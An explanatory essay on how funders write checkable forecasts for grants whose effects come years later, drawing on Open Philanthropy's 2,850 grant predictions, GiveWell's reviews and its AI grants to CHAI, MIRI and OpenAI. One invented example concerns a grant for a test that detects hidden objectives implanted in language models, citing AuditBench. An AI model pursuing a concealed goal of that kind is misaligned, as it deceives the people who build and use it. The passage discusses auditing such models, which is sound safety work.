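# Writing resolvable predictions for grants and programs whose effects come years later

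## What it means to attach a prediction to a grant

A grant prediction is a forecast that a funder writes down when it decides to give money and later checks against what happened. A foundation that funds a research group might record a 70% chance that the group will publish its data by the end of the following year. A ministry that adopts a training scheme might record how much it expects the scheme to raise earnings. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, it wanted to state the predictions already implicit in its decisions and look back on them later.

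Predictions about whether a grant will achieve its purpose are fairly easy to check when the results should come soon, but much harder when the results are decades away or when judging success requires knowing what would have happened without the grant. For example, a funder of AI safety research wants AI systems to cause less serious harm in ten or twenty years, but during the grant it can check only forecasts about hires, papers and software.

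### The parts of a recorded forecast

A resolvable prediction is a forecast that can later be marked true or false or given a value. It needs an event, a date, a probability, resolution criteria (the written rules for deciding the outcome) and a resolver (the person or panel who applies them). Funders' forms can include less. Open Philanthropy's has columns for the probability, the event, the date and the eventual score, and leaves the criteria to the wording of the event.

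The wording of a prediction matters a lot. People who work on AI often quote their "p(doom)", the probability they give to a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean literal extinction while others also count lesser disasters. So two people who answer 10% and 20% may not disagree.

A prediction needs a date because an undated one can come true but can never come out false, since the event may still happen. Prieto (2022) made this point in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, a review of Open Philanthropy's forecasts. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, showed that anyone who looks back on events without a fixed timetable will see too many that came early, because the late ones have yet to occur. Suppose a funder makes twenty forecasts that some government will adopt a grantee's proposal by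 2035, and four have come true by 2030. The other sixteen can't fail until 2035, so an analyst who counted only resolved forecasts would find four successes out of four. Leaving every forecast out of the tally until its date has passed, even if it has already come true, avoids this bias.

A prediction may be impossible to resolve on time if its criteria depend on work that nobody has yet done. In January 2022, GiveWell, which recommends grants mostly in global health, made a grant to the charity Evidence Action for a program of chlorine dispensers. It gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 its own best estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness would be at least "6x to 8x" that of giving people cash. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that GiveWell had not updated the estimate by then because it had too little new data. The wording is also ambiguous, because a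 resolver could argue for either answer if the updated estimate were seven times cash.

### Why funders bother

Prieto lists his colleague Luke Muehlhauser's reasons for making predictions. One is that there is some evidence that people who make numerical forecasts and check them become more accurate. Another is that a number is clearer than a phrase like "seems likely", which a grant officer may use to mean 55% or 90% without the person who approves the grant being able to tell which. Writing the number down also gives the funder a record of how much it expected of a grantee at the start, which is easy to forget.

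Muehlhauser's remaining reason, accountability, is the most interesting one for grants with distant effects. He argues that a funder may never find out whether its money caused a grantee to succeed, but it can at least check whether the things it predicted happened about as often as it predicted. That is a reasonable thing to want, but it tests whether the funder foresaw events, not whether the money helped. For example, a grant officer could correctly predict that a team will publish three papers even if the papers are of no use to anyone.

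The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. An 85% forecast scores 0.0225 if the event happens and 0.7225 if it does not, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. GiveWell reviewed the 198 forecasts that had resolved, out of 660 it had made about grants between 2021 and 2023. Those in the 10% to 20% band averaged 17%, but 25% of the events had happened, so GiveWell had been slightly too pessimistic there. A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing little. In Prieto's example, a forecaster says 50% about whether each of many randomly chosen stocks will rise, in a market that is flat overall, and is perfectly calibrated but no help to an investor.

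### An invented grant

Suppose a funder gives $1 million over two years, starting in January 2027, to a team building a test for hidden objectives in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without revealing it to the people who build or use it. *AuditBench* (2026), a real example of this kind of research, presents 56 language models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviors so that others can measure which auditing tools find them.

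The funder's reasoning has four steps. The team releases the test, two frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) report using it, a test result changes a decision about releasing a model, and AI causes less harm by 2040 than it otherwise would have. The table gives one prediction for each step, with invented probabilities.

| Link | Prediction | Probability | What the resolver does |
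|---|---|---|---|
| Tool released | By December 31, 2028, the team will publish the test's code, with results on at least 20 models that carry an implanted objective. | 85% | Opens the public code page and counts |
| Developers use it | By June 30, 2030, at least two of five named developers will state in a published safety report that they ran the test on a model before its release. | 30% | Reads the five companies' reports |
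| Decision changed | By December 31, 2031, at least one of the five will delay, restrict or cancel a release and publicly give the test's result as a reason. | 5% | Searches company statements; silence counts as "no" |
| Less harm | By December 31, 2040, no catastrophe directly caused by AI will have killed more than 10% of the world's population. | 90% | Consults death figures and rules on the cause |

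The forecast about the tool is a milestone prediction, which is about something the grantee does or produces. The forecasts about the developers' reports and the changed release are uptake predictions, which are about whether people outside the project use, cite or act on its work. The forecast for 2040 is an impact prediction, which is about the final effect the grant is meant to have.

A resolver could settle the milestone prediction in ten minutes, but the answer would matter little by itself, because a test protects people only if someone runs it. Good performance in the laboratory doesn't guarantee that a tool will be useful later, either. *AuditBench* gave its auditing tools to an AI agent that investigated the models, and found that tools that did well in isolation often failed to improve the agent's results. Uptake is closer to what the funder wants, but evidence of it depends on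 what companies choose to publish. A changed release decision would be more valuable still, but it may be hard to verify. A company might hold back a model because of the test and never explain why, and the prediction would then resolve as false even though what the funder hoped for had happened.

The impact prediction is the most clearly connected to the grant's purpose, but the funder learns least about the grant from it. Its threshold comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public on the chance of a disaster on that scale. The threshold makes the event fairly definite, but the prediction covers only the gravest harm. If the world reaches 2040 without such a disaster, the prediction comes out true whether or not the test had any effect. There is also no way to resolve the phrase in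 the funder's own reasoning, "less harm than there would otherwise have been".

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that people can settle properly are often of doubtful relevance to long-run risks, and clearly relevant questions may take decades to settle. They recommend using a mixture of both.

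### Why not forecast the final effect directly?

A grant's effect on the probability of catastrophe is too small for a funder to skip the intermediate links and estimate it directly, by asking forecasters for the probability with the grant and without it and subtracting.

With the invented probabilities, an 85% chance that the test is released and a 35% chance that two developers then report using it give a roughly 30% chance of both. If there is then a one-in-six chance that a result publicly changes a release decision, the chance of all three is 5%. Suppose that the changed decision lowers a 10% risk of catastrophe by one in 50,000, and that nothing else would have caught the problem. The expected reduction is 5% of one in 50,000, or one in a million, which lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9999%.

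A grant that lowers existential risk by only one in a million can still be a good one. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an essay commissioned by the charity analysts at SoGive, estimates that technical AI safety research lowers existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $1.8 million to $1.25 billion spent. At those rates, $1 million lowers the risk by between 0.08 and 56 in a million. SoGive doubted several of the inputs, and the width of the range reflects how little anyone knows, but one in a million is well within it.

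Forecasts of the risk vary by far more than the grant's effect, for reasons that have nothing to do with any grant. In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Other researchers in the survey gave a median of 10% when asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The gap of five percentage points is 50,000 times the effect of the invented grant, and about 900 times the effect at the most favorable end of the essay's range.

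The form of the answer can affect estimates even more than the wording of the question. The same survey report cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates dropped when people first saw examples of very unlikely events. Estimates also depend on who answers. In a 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, while the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record on short-range questions, gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, with rewards for good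 arguments.

Even if the forecasters were perfect, scoring could not reveal the difference. If the true risk is 9.9999%, a forecaster who ignores the grant and says 10% will have a Brier score that is worse, on average, by the square of the error, which is one trillionth. An experiment could not reveal it either, because by the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect would need about 1.4 trillion worlds with the grant and as many without it. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* makes the same objection, that nobody can start several possible worlds and try a different strategy in each. It recommends estimating the chance of success at each step and looking at intermediate outputs, which brings the funder back to the chain.

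### Four difficulties

Anyone who writes predictions along such a chain has to deal with long delays, the lack of a comparison, the temptation to make easy claims, and pressure on grantees.

The most obvious of them is the long wait. The funder of the invented test will probably decide on a renewal in 2028, when only the milestone prediction is due, and must wait until 2041 to settle the forecast about catastrophe. Even the nearer dates slip, and GiveWell concluded from its review that both it and the organizations it works with are often too optimistic about timelines.

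Even a funder who could wait forever would never observe the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened had the decision gone the other way. Perhaps another team would have released an equally good test eight months later. In that case the $1 million bought the test eight months sooner, but every prediction in the table would be the same.

Grant officers who choose their own questions are drawn to easy ones, because safe forecasts get better Brier scores. An officer who makes only well-calibrated 95% forecasts, such as that the team will hire an engineer, can expect a score of about 0.05. An equally well-calibrated colleague who asks the 30% question about developers can expect 0.21, about four times worse, even though that question is more useful.

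A forecast puts pressure on grantees when it is shared outside the funder. GiveWell publishes its forecasts on its grant pages, where grantees can read them. If a funder tied renewal or payment to such a forecast, the grantee would have a reason to make it come true in the easiest way. Measures tend to become less reliable once people are rewarded for changing them, which is known as Goodhart's law. The team with the invented grant might persuade two developers to run the test once on an unimportant model and mention it in a safety report. The count of developers would rise from zero to two without changing any release decision.

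## Three AI grants by Open Philanthropy, 2016–2017

Between August 2016 and March 2017, Open Philanthropy made three grants to groups working on the risks of advanced AI and prepared to judge each one differently. It wrote down one forecast for its $5.55 million grant to a new research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Before giving $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, it had twelve researchers review MIRI's work. The largest grant, $30 million, went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, but for that grant Open Philanthropy listed questions to ask later and attached no probabilities.

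### One forecast for the Berkeley center

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence studies, among other things, how AI systems could learn what people value. Its leader, Stuart Russell, co-wrote one of the most widely used textbooks on AI. When Open Philanthropy recommended the grant, it gave a 50% chance that two years later the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and that "one or more of our relevant technical advisors" would think the center had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

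The forecast gives a single probability that both conditions hold. If the conditions are independent, an officer who was 95% sure of the reputation and 53% sure of the spending would write 50%, and so would an officer who was about 71% sure of each. If the forecast came out false, a reader could not tell which condition had failed.

The spending condition was largely a forecast of what other funders would give. Open Philanthropy's grant was about $1.1 million a year. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to give a large sum soon. Together, the two grants would have given the center between $1.8 million and $2.1 million a year, close to the threshold.

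Open Philanthropy could also raise the center's spending above the forecast threshold through its own grants. It supported the center's work through a separate nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which hired machine learning researchers for the center. Open Philanthropy dates the first of these grants to July 2017, inside the two-year window. The forecast doesn't specify whether salaries paid by another organization count as the center's spending. Berkeley staff also read the grant page before it went public, so the center knew the figure, and increasing spending is relatively easy for a grantee.

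The reputation condition was easier to meet than it looks. Open Philanthropy consulted four technical advisors on AI that year. If each had an independent 50% chance of rating the center's reputation as good, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did and a 31% chance that at least three did. Advisors who talk to each other tend to agree, so the real gap is smaller, but the "one or more" wording still makes a "yes" more likely. Russell was already prominent, and a center he led would have had to do rather badly to lack a decent reputation after two years.

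Asking experts is still a sensible way to judge research, because in a tally of papers a trivial one counts the same as an important one. But this forecast doesn't name its expert advisors, so the funder could choose them afterwards. It also asks them what other people in the "field" think of the center, and "field" could mean AI safety or machine learning as a whole. A stricter version would be: "In September 2018, at least six of these ten machine learning professors, none of whom has worked with the center or taken money from Open Philanthropy, will rate its research at least as highly as that of a typical group in their own department."

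Neither condition concerns AI risk, or even the nearer-term benefits that Open Philanthropy gave as its reasons. It hoped the center would draw new researchers into AI safety, give existing ones more time for it, and establish the subject within machine learning. A checkable forecast about the first aim might be that, by August 2018, at least five doctoral students with no earlier publications on AI safety will publish on it with the center's support. Some of them might have taken up the subject anyway, but this forecast would reflect what the funder wanted much better than a spending total would.

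Open Philanthropy appears never to have published the outcome of its forecast, and there seems to be no public figure for the center's spending in 2018. The funder would have learned little about its accuracy from the outcome, because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the predicted event happens.

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists a further $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed the original grant with $11,955,246 over five years (a figure it updated in 2024), more than double the earlier annual rate. It explained that the money would let the center expand its research and student training, but it did not revisit the forecast. The renewal suggests that the funder was satisfied, but a reader cannot tell whether the center had met the test Open Philanthropy set in 2016.

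### The review of MIRI's papers

MIRI was harder to assess, because few people outside it had the background to judge its work. Its main program, Agent Foundations, used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoning system would work, in the hope that the theory would help people build safe ones. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results, and MIRI sent five. Four were about "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. The fifth was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

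Two of the four technical advisors reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The remaining result, on "logical induction", was not yet written up, so only the program officer Daniel Dewey and the advisor Paul Christiano reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research. At the end, the staff and advisors met for a whole day.

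Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. The reviewers mostly found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisors compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years. It still gave $500,000, partly because it doubted its own assessment and partly because it valued MIRI's early writing on the problem of aligning AI with human values.

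MIRI had predicted this response. Before the reviews, it told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be so whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Its executive director, Nate Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, later published the odds he had sent to the grant's main investigator, Nick Beckstead. They included these probabilities for the outside reviewers' verdicts:

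| Paper | Good | "Meh" | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Proof-Producing Reflection | 10% | 65% | 25% |

The largest surprise was the last paper, whose outside reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. If that counts as "good", Soares had given the result a 10% probability. He and Beckstead had not set a rule for turning a written review into one of the three ratings.

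### When a review can change a funder's mind

If MIRI was right that the reviews would come out the same way regardless, they could not help Open Philanthropy decide whether MIRI had made progress. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why:

*odds of progress after the review = odds before × (chance of that review if there was progress ÷ chance of that review if there was none)*

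Suppose Open Philanthropy initially thought progress and no progress equally likely, and a reviewer had an 80% chance of being unimpressed whether or not there was progress. The likelihood ratio for an unimpressed review is 80/80, or 1, so that review leaves the probability of progress at 50%. A favorable review does too, because its ratio is 20/20. A hundred such reviews would cost a lot of money without changing the funder's estimate.

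But MIRI said only that reviewers would *probably* be unimpressed either way, and a test can be informative even if its most likely result is the same under both hypotheses. Suppose that a reviewer would be unimpressed 65% of the time if there was progress and 95% of the time if there was none. An unimpressed review then lowers the probability of progress from 50% to 41%, a favorable one raises it to 88%, and four independent unimpressed reviews lower it to 18%.

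In both of these cases, the overall chance of a favorable review is 20%, the figure Soares gave for *Inductive Coherence*, so we can't tell from his odds whether the test was worth running. For each paper, Open Philanthropy needed to know the chance of a favorable review if MIRI had made substantial progress and the chance if it had not. Any funder can ask for these two numbers before paying for an evaluation, and should look for another test if they are close.

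There are reasons to think the reviews were informative. The advisors included Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI, and Dewey's 100 hours gave MIRI more attention than most applicants get anywhere. It is also convenient for a grantee to say that a bad result would mean nothing. But MIRI said this before it could know the verdict, and Soares agreed with several of the criticisms. He thought that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was especially compelling alone. MIRI was interested in them because their simple methods did not combine easily, and trying to combine them had led to logical induction. A reviewer who saw just one of the papers could hardly have noticed this.

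Beckstead had invited MIRI to propose a better test. Soares's reply already contained one candidate, a 70% chance that Christiano would think the two papers together were real progress on logical uncertainty. Christiano knew enough about the problem that his opinion might well have depended on whether the progress was real. But he was less independent than the professors, a common difficulty in small fields, where the people who understand the work best have often worked with its authors. Outsiders cannot resolve Soares's forecast, because Open Philanthropy published the reviews without names.

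The conditions for later support, by contrast, were too easy to meet. Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI thoroughly after two years, and would then probably want a stronger case for the research, impressive results from a newer program on machine learning, or "new positive impact along some other dimension". Almost any organization could meet the last of these conditions.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

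Open Philanthropy increased its support sooner than it had planned. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, two and a half times the annual rate of the first grant. It had made several other AI safety grants since the first grant, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction, which no outside academic had reviewed in 2016.

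The reviewer was a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors, and the machine learning community generally, regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met these criteria to a similar extent and was as excited about MIRI's work. It was still skeptical because of the opinions of most of its advisors.

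These criteria are a clear improvement on the "relevant technical advisors" of the Berkeley forecast. But the weight of a single favorable opinion depends on how many people the funder asked, and Open Philanthropy did not give that number. Suppose a funder thinks some research has a 10% chance of being very valuable, and that each expert has a 30% chance of being enthusiastic if it is and a 10% chance if it is not. If the funder asks one expert, who is enthusiastic, the probability that the research is very valuable rises to 25%. If it asks ten and learns only that at least one was enthusiastic, the probability rises to 14%, because ten experts would include an enthusiast about two-thirds of the time even if the research were not very valuable.

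Open Philanthropy concluded that the case for MIRI's research having "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" had become much more robust. That conclusion is a reasonable ground for a grant, but no later event could show it to be false, because there may have been a nontrivial chance even if the research comes to nothing.

### OpenAI and the board seat

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years in return for a partnership. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this influence. It said that events ten or more years away were very hard to predict, and that working closely with OpenAI would help it react to many possible futures.

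That is a fair reason to avoid forecasts about the 2030s, but it doesn't rule out forecasts about the three years of the grant. Open Philanthropy planned to ask in its follow-up whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities or changes in its own thinking, whether OpenAI still seemed to be one of the few leading AI research groups, and how well it agreed with OpenAI's leaders about AI risk.

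The question about concrete differences could become this prediction, with an invented probability: "By March 31, 2020, OpenAI's board will adopt at least one written safety policy that its minutes record Karnofsky as having proposed (60%)." A lawyer with access to the minutes could resolve it in an afternoon. But it leaves out influence outside meetings, such as a conversation that persuades a researcher to work on safety, which the original question covers. It would also come true if the policy were trivial, or if another director would have proposed it a month later. The prediction omits changes in Open Philanthropy's own thinking too, though this matters less because a funder that spends three years close to a laboratory will almost certainly change its mind about something.

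The question about OpenAI's standing is easier to turn into a resolvable prediction: "In March 2020, at least three of five named professors will list OpenAI among the five groups most likely to develop transformative AI (75%)." The professors would have to be independent, because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisors when it ranked OpenAI as a leading group in 2017. Two of those advisors, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were OpenAI researchers, so if the prediction had used the Berkeley forecast's wording, an OpenAI employee could have resolved it. Open Philanthropy disclosed that the two men worked at OpenAI, and also that they lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

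This version keeps most of the original question, but the answer wouldn't show whether the grant did any good. Open Philanthropy wanted a seat at a leading laboratory because influence there would matter more. People who think the grant was harmful would also expect OpenAI to be a leader, because they object that the money helped it advance. Both sides should predict "yes", so by Bayes' rule the answer cannot change either side's view of the grant.

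### What became of the partnership

Karnofsky defended the grant in a January 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that faster AI progress is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare, but rejected the view that OpenAI had been a negative force overall. He thought it had set some important precedents and cared more about AI risk than the company that would probably exist in its place. He also said the grant was not simply a boost to OpenAI, because much of its purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions.

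The critics he was responding to believe that OpenAI sped up AI development and added to the hype around it, so a funder worried about AI risk should not have helped it at all. The size of the grant counts somewhat against this view. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* puts Microsoft's investment between 2019 and 2023 at $13 billion, more than 400 times as much as the grant. Still, early money can matter more than its size suggests. The two sides disagree mainly about what OpenAI would have become without the grant, and no prediction could have resolved that.

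Another reading is that the board seat was worth having but carried less power than it seemed to. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, reports that Karnofsky resigned in the fall of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start the rival company Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, had joined the board that September. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a news report that the researchers who left to found Anthropic had first tried and failed to persuade the board to push out the chief executive, Sam Altman. If the dates in these accounts are right, Karnofsky was a director at the time.

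The board did remove Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the directors for years and that they learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, in remarks reproduced in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member): We learned about ChatGPT*. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early donor who accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding purpose. She said doubts had grown about whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the for-profit company beneath it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, PBS's *Jury sides with OpenAI* reports, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had neglected safety.

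These events came after the three years of the grant, and mostly after Karnofsky had left, so they are weak evidence about what he achieved on the board and better evidence about the power that came with the seat. A 2017 forecast that OpenAI's board would still have the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 would have resolved as true, because the board used that authority. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if some other event happens first, would have been more useful. An example is "If the board dismisses the chief executive against his wishes, he will still be out of the job 90 days later," which would have resolved as false. If Karnofsky's colleagues had given it only a 40% chance in 2017, they would have had a reason to ask for firmer guarantees than a seat on the board.

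## Which claims grantmakers write down: Open Philanthropy's 2,850 predictions

The Berkeley forecast was one of the first that Open Philanthropy recorded. By March 16, 2022, its staff had written 2,850 predictions about grants. Prieto reviewed the predictions that June and found them reasonably well calibrated, except that officers gave eight events more than a 90% chance and only five happened. The record also shows which claims officers write down when they can choose freely, and which of those they later check.

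### How a prediction enters the record

To recommend a grant, an Open Philanthropy officer writes an internal document covering the case for it, the doubts about it and the practical details, with an optional table for predictions. Open Philanthropy asks officers for any predictions they are "willing to make" and suggests looking through the write-up for "expectations or worries" that could become predictions. It also asks for a calendar date instead of a phrase like "in one year". Write-ups typically contained three to eight predictions, and Open Philanthropy averaged about one prediction for every $1 million it gave.

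After approving a grant, Open Philanthropy copies the table into its grants database. If the grantee asks for more money, the officer marks the old predictions true, false or "not assessed" while investigating the renewal, because the officer is already reviewing how the first grant went. If there is no renewal, Open Philanthropy asks the officer to mark the predictions after their dates pass.

In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, the slides for a talk at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, Prieto (2022) filled in the form with sample predictions about the institute. He gave an 80% chance that it would hire at least two postdoctoral researchers by July 1, 2022, and a 40% chance that it would run a workshop on forecasting existential risk by the same date. He had already marked the workshop prediction "True", with the comment "I'm here!" That prediction was very easy to resolve,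 but its outcome doesn't show whether the workshop did any good.

### The predictions that nobody resolved

Of the 2,850 predictions, 1,345 had come due. Officers had marked 743 of those, or 55%, true or false.

| Status in March 2022 | Predictions |
|---|---|
| True | 382 |
| False | 361 |
| "Not assessed" | 115 |
| Overdue, with no mark yet | 487 |
| Not yet due | 1,448 |
| No end date | 57 |

About 51% of the predictions that officers had marked true or false came true. Including the overdue predictions would raise that figure to 71% if they all came true and lower it to 31% if none did. Neither extreme is likely, but Prieto warns against treating the overdue predictions as a random sample. Many belonged to active grants that were still candidates for renewal. Those grantees may have done more of what their officers hoped than grantees whose funding had ended, in which case the resolved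 predictions understate how well the grants did.

Of the 115 "not assessed" predictions, some were too vague to settle, some would have taken too long to check, some depended on a condition that was never met, and some concerned grants that Open Philanthropy never made. Prieto had no figures for how common each reason was. Unmet conditions and cancelled grants do little harm to the record. Vague wording and long checking times probably do more, because they tend to remove the predictions closest to a grant's purpose. "The grantee will change how regulators think about AI" is vaguer and takes longer to check than "the grantee will hire a lawyer". So even if officers had written a balanced mix, the predictions with a clear answer would lean toward hires.

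### What the predictions were about

Prieto published seven examples. He chose them as illustrations, so they may not be representative of the whole database, but they show the range of what officers wrote.

| Prediction, in brief | Probability | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The grantee will have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 1, 2018 | 70% | Milestone |
| The grantee will hire analysts and support staff within 3 months, then senior associates and a communications person within 6 to 9 months | 60% | Milestone |
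| The project will find about 100 geographically diverse advocates and groups to receive smaller grants | 70% | Milestone |
| Someone will run a human challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine candidate by July 1, 2022 | 20% | Uptake |
| The grantee will play a lead role in winning more than 20 new cage-free commitments by the end of 2019, which would help more than 20 million hens if companies keep them | Not given | Uptake, with an impact estimate |
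| An expert whom Open Philanthropy trusts will think the work "very good" after two years | 75% | Expert opinion |
| Open Philanthropy will want to renew the grant | 80% | The funder's own decision |

A human challenge trial deliberately infects volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine. The forecast about such a trial counts as an uptake prediction if the grantee was campaigning for these trials, but it would come true no matter who persuaded the researchers to run the trial.

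The forecast about hens comes closest to an impact prediction. It gives a number of animals, but the 20 million is the number of hens that the companies' promises would cover, so a resolver would not need to look at a farm. A true impact prediction would be something like "by the end of 2024, at least 10 million hens that supply these companies will live outside cages". Resolving that would have taken five more years and an audit of the companies' suppliers. Because the forecast includes the phrase "a lead role", the resolver must also decide how much credit the grantee deserves. Several charities may have lobbied the same company, and each may honestly believe that it led.

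A renewal forecast takes seconds to write, the officer resolves it in the ordinary course of work, and it reflects everything the funder has learned about the grantee, including things nobody thought to predict. But the officer who wrote it usually has a large say in whether the grant is renewed. A funder could also renew a grant that achieved nothing, or decline to renew an excellent one because its own budget or priorities had changed.

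Open Philanthropy tracks whether each prediction describes a good or a bad event, and Prieto told a reader of its post on the Effective Altruism Forum that only 2% described a bad one. That is roughly 60 of the 2,850, even though the instructions invite officers to look for worries. The shortage doesn't matter when the bad event is simply the failure of a good one, since a 70% chance of a hire already implies a 30% chance of no hire. But some harms aren't the reverse of any hoped-for success. An officer who funds a center that trains AI safety researchers might worry that most of its graduates will go on to make AI systems more powerful instead. Forecasts about hires, papers or budgets wouldn't record that worry, so the funder couldn't later check whether anyone had foreseen the problem.

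### Why a good score may reflect easy questions

Suppose an event has a true probability of *p* and an officer writes down *q*. The event happens with probability *p*, and the Brier score is then (1 − *q*)². Otherwise it is *q*². The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero for a perfectly calibrated officer, who writes *q* = *p*. The term *p*(1 − *p*) remains because it depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for a 50% question and 0.0475 for a 95% question, which is why safe claims score so well.

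Comparing the score with a baseline does not remove the problem. Open Philanthropy's predictions had an average Brier score of 0.217, which Prieto compares with the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. An officer could write fifty claims at 95%, such as "the grantee will still have a website next year", and fifty at 5%, such as "the grantee will triple its staff by spring". The baseline would still be 0.25, but a calibrated officer would score about 0.0475, which would look excellent even though the claims were easy to predict.

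The standard breakdown of the Brier score misleads in the same way. It adds a penalty for poor calibration to the uncertainty of the whole set of events, then subtracts a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For Open Philanthropy, this comes to 0.004 + 0.250 − 0.037 = 0.217. The officer with the hundred trivial claims would get a credit of about 0.20, more than five times as large, for predictions a stranger could have made.

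Open Philanthropy's officers don't seem to have padded their scores like this. They gave about half of the resolved predictions (381 of 743) a probability above 40% and no higher than 70%. Only 44 were at 10% or below, and 8 were above 90%. One reader of Open Philanthropy's post suggested that officers had instead picked the questions they were most uncertain about, and Prieto agreed that this was possible.

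Officers seem to favor claims that are easy to think of, write and check, even if the outcomes are hard to predict. One example is whether a grantee will make a planned hire, where the odds may be about even because the job market is tight. Prieto reports that officers produced most forecasts in seconds or minutes. In that time, it is much easier to copy a hiring plan from the grantee's budget than to work out what a regulator would do differently in three years if the grant succeeded.

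Another reader thought that officers might also prefer to predict unimportant things, because being wrong about them is less embarrassing. Prieto worried instead that officers have no reason to take more care over important predictions, because a miss gets the same Brier penalty whatever the subject.

One reader suggested having a colleague read the write-up and choose the questions, which would stop officers from avoiding awkward subjects. Prieto replied that Open Philanthropy was trying something similar, but he doubted that it would scale, because the colleague would need a lot of background, officers had little time to supply it, and most of it was confidential. Another reader used dice to set the thresholds in his own forecasts. The officer who predicted staff in "at least two" European countries could have rolled a die for the number and then given whatever probability fitted it. This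 takes little effort and stops the officer from choosing an easy number, but the officer still chooses the subject.

### Long-range predictions that score as well as short ones

About half of the predictions (49%) looked no more than two years ahead, and only 13% looked four years or more ahead. Prieto found no clear relationship between the predictions' accuracy and how far ahead they looked. This may not mean that officers can predict four years ahead as well as one, though it would be encouraging for funders of work with distant effects if they could.

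The *p*(1 − *p*) term gives a less encouraging explanation. Suppose that officers can reach 70% confidence on a typical question about next year, for an expected score of 0.21, but only 50% on a typical question about five years from now, for an expected score of 0.25. An officer who notices this will write down only those five-year claims that still feel 70% likely. Their expected score is then 0.21 again, and a graph of accuracy against time is flat even though officers can foresee less at five years.

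Prieto suspects something like this. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament whose organizers set the questions, accuracy fell as the time horizon lengthened. On PredictionBook, a website where users write their own questions, long-range predictions scored better than short-range ones, presumably because people attempted only the easy long-range questions. Open Philanthropy's officers also choose their own questions.

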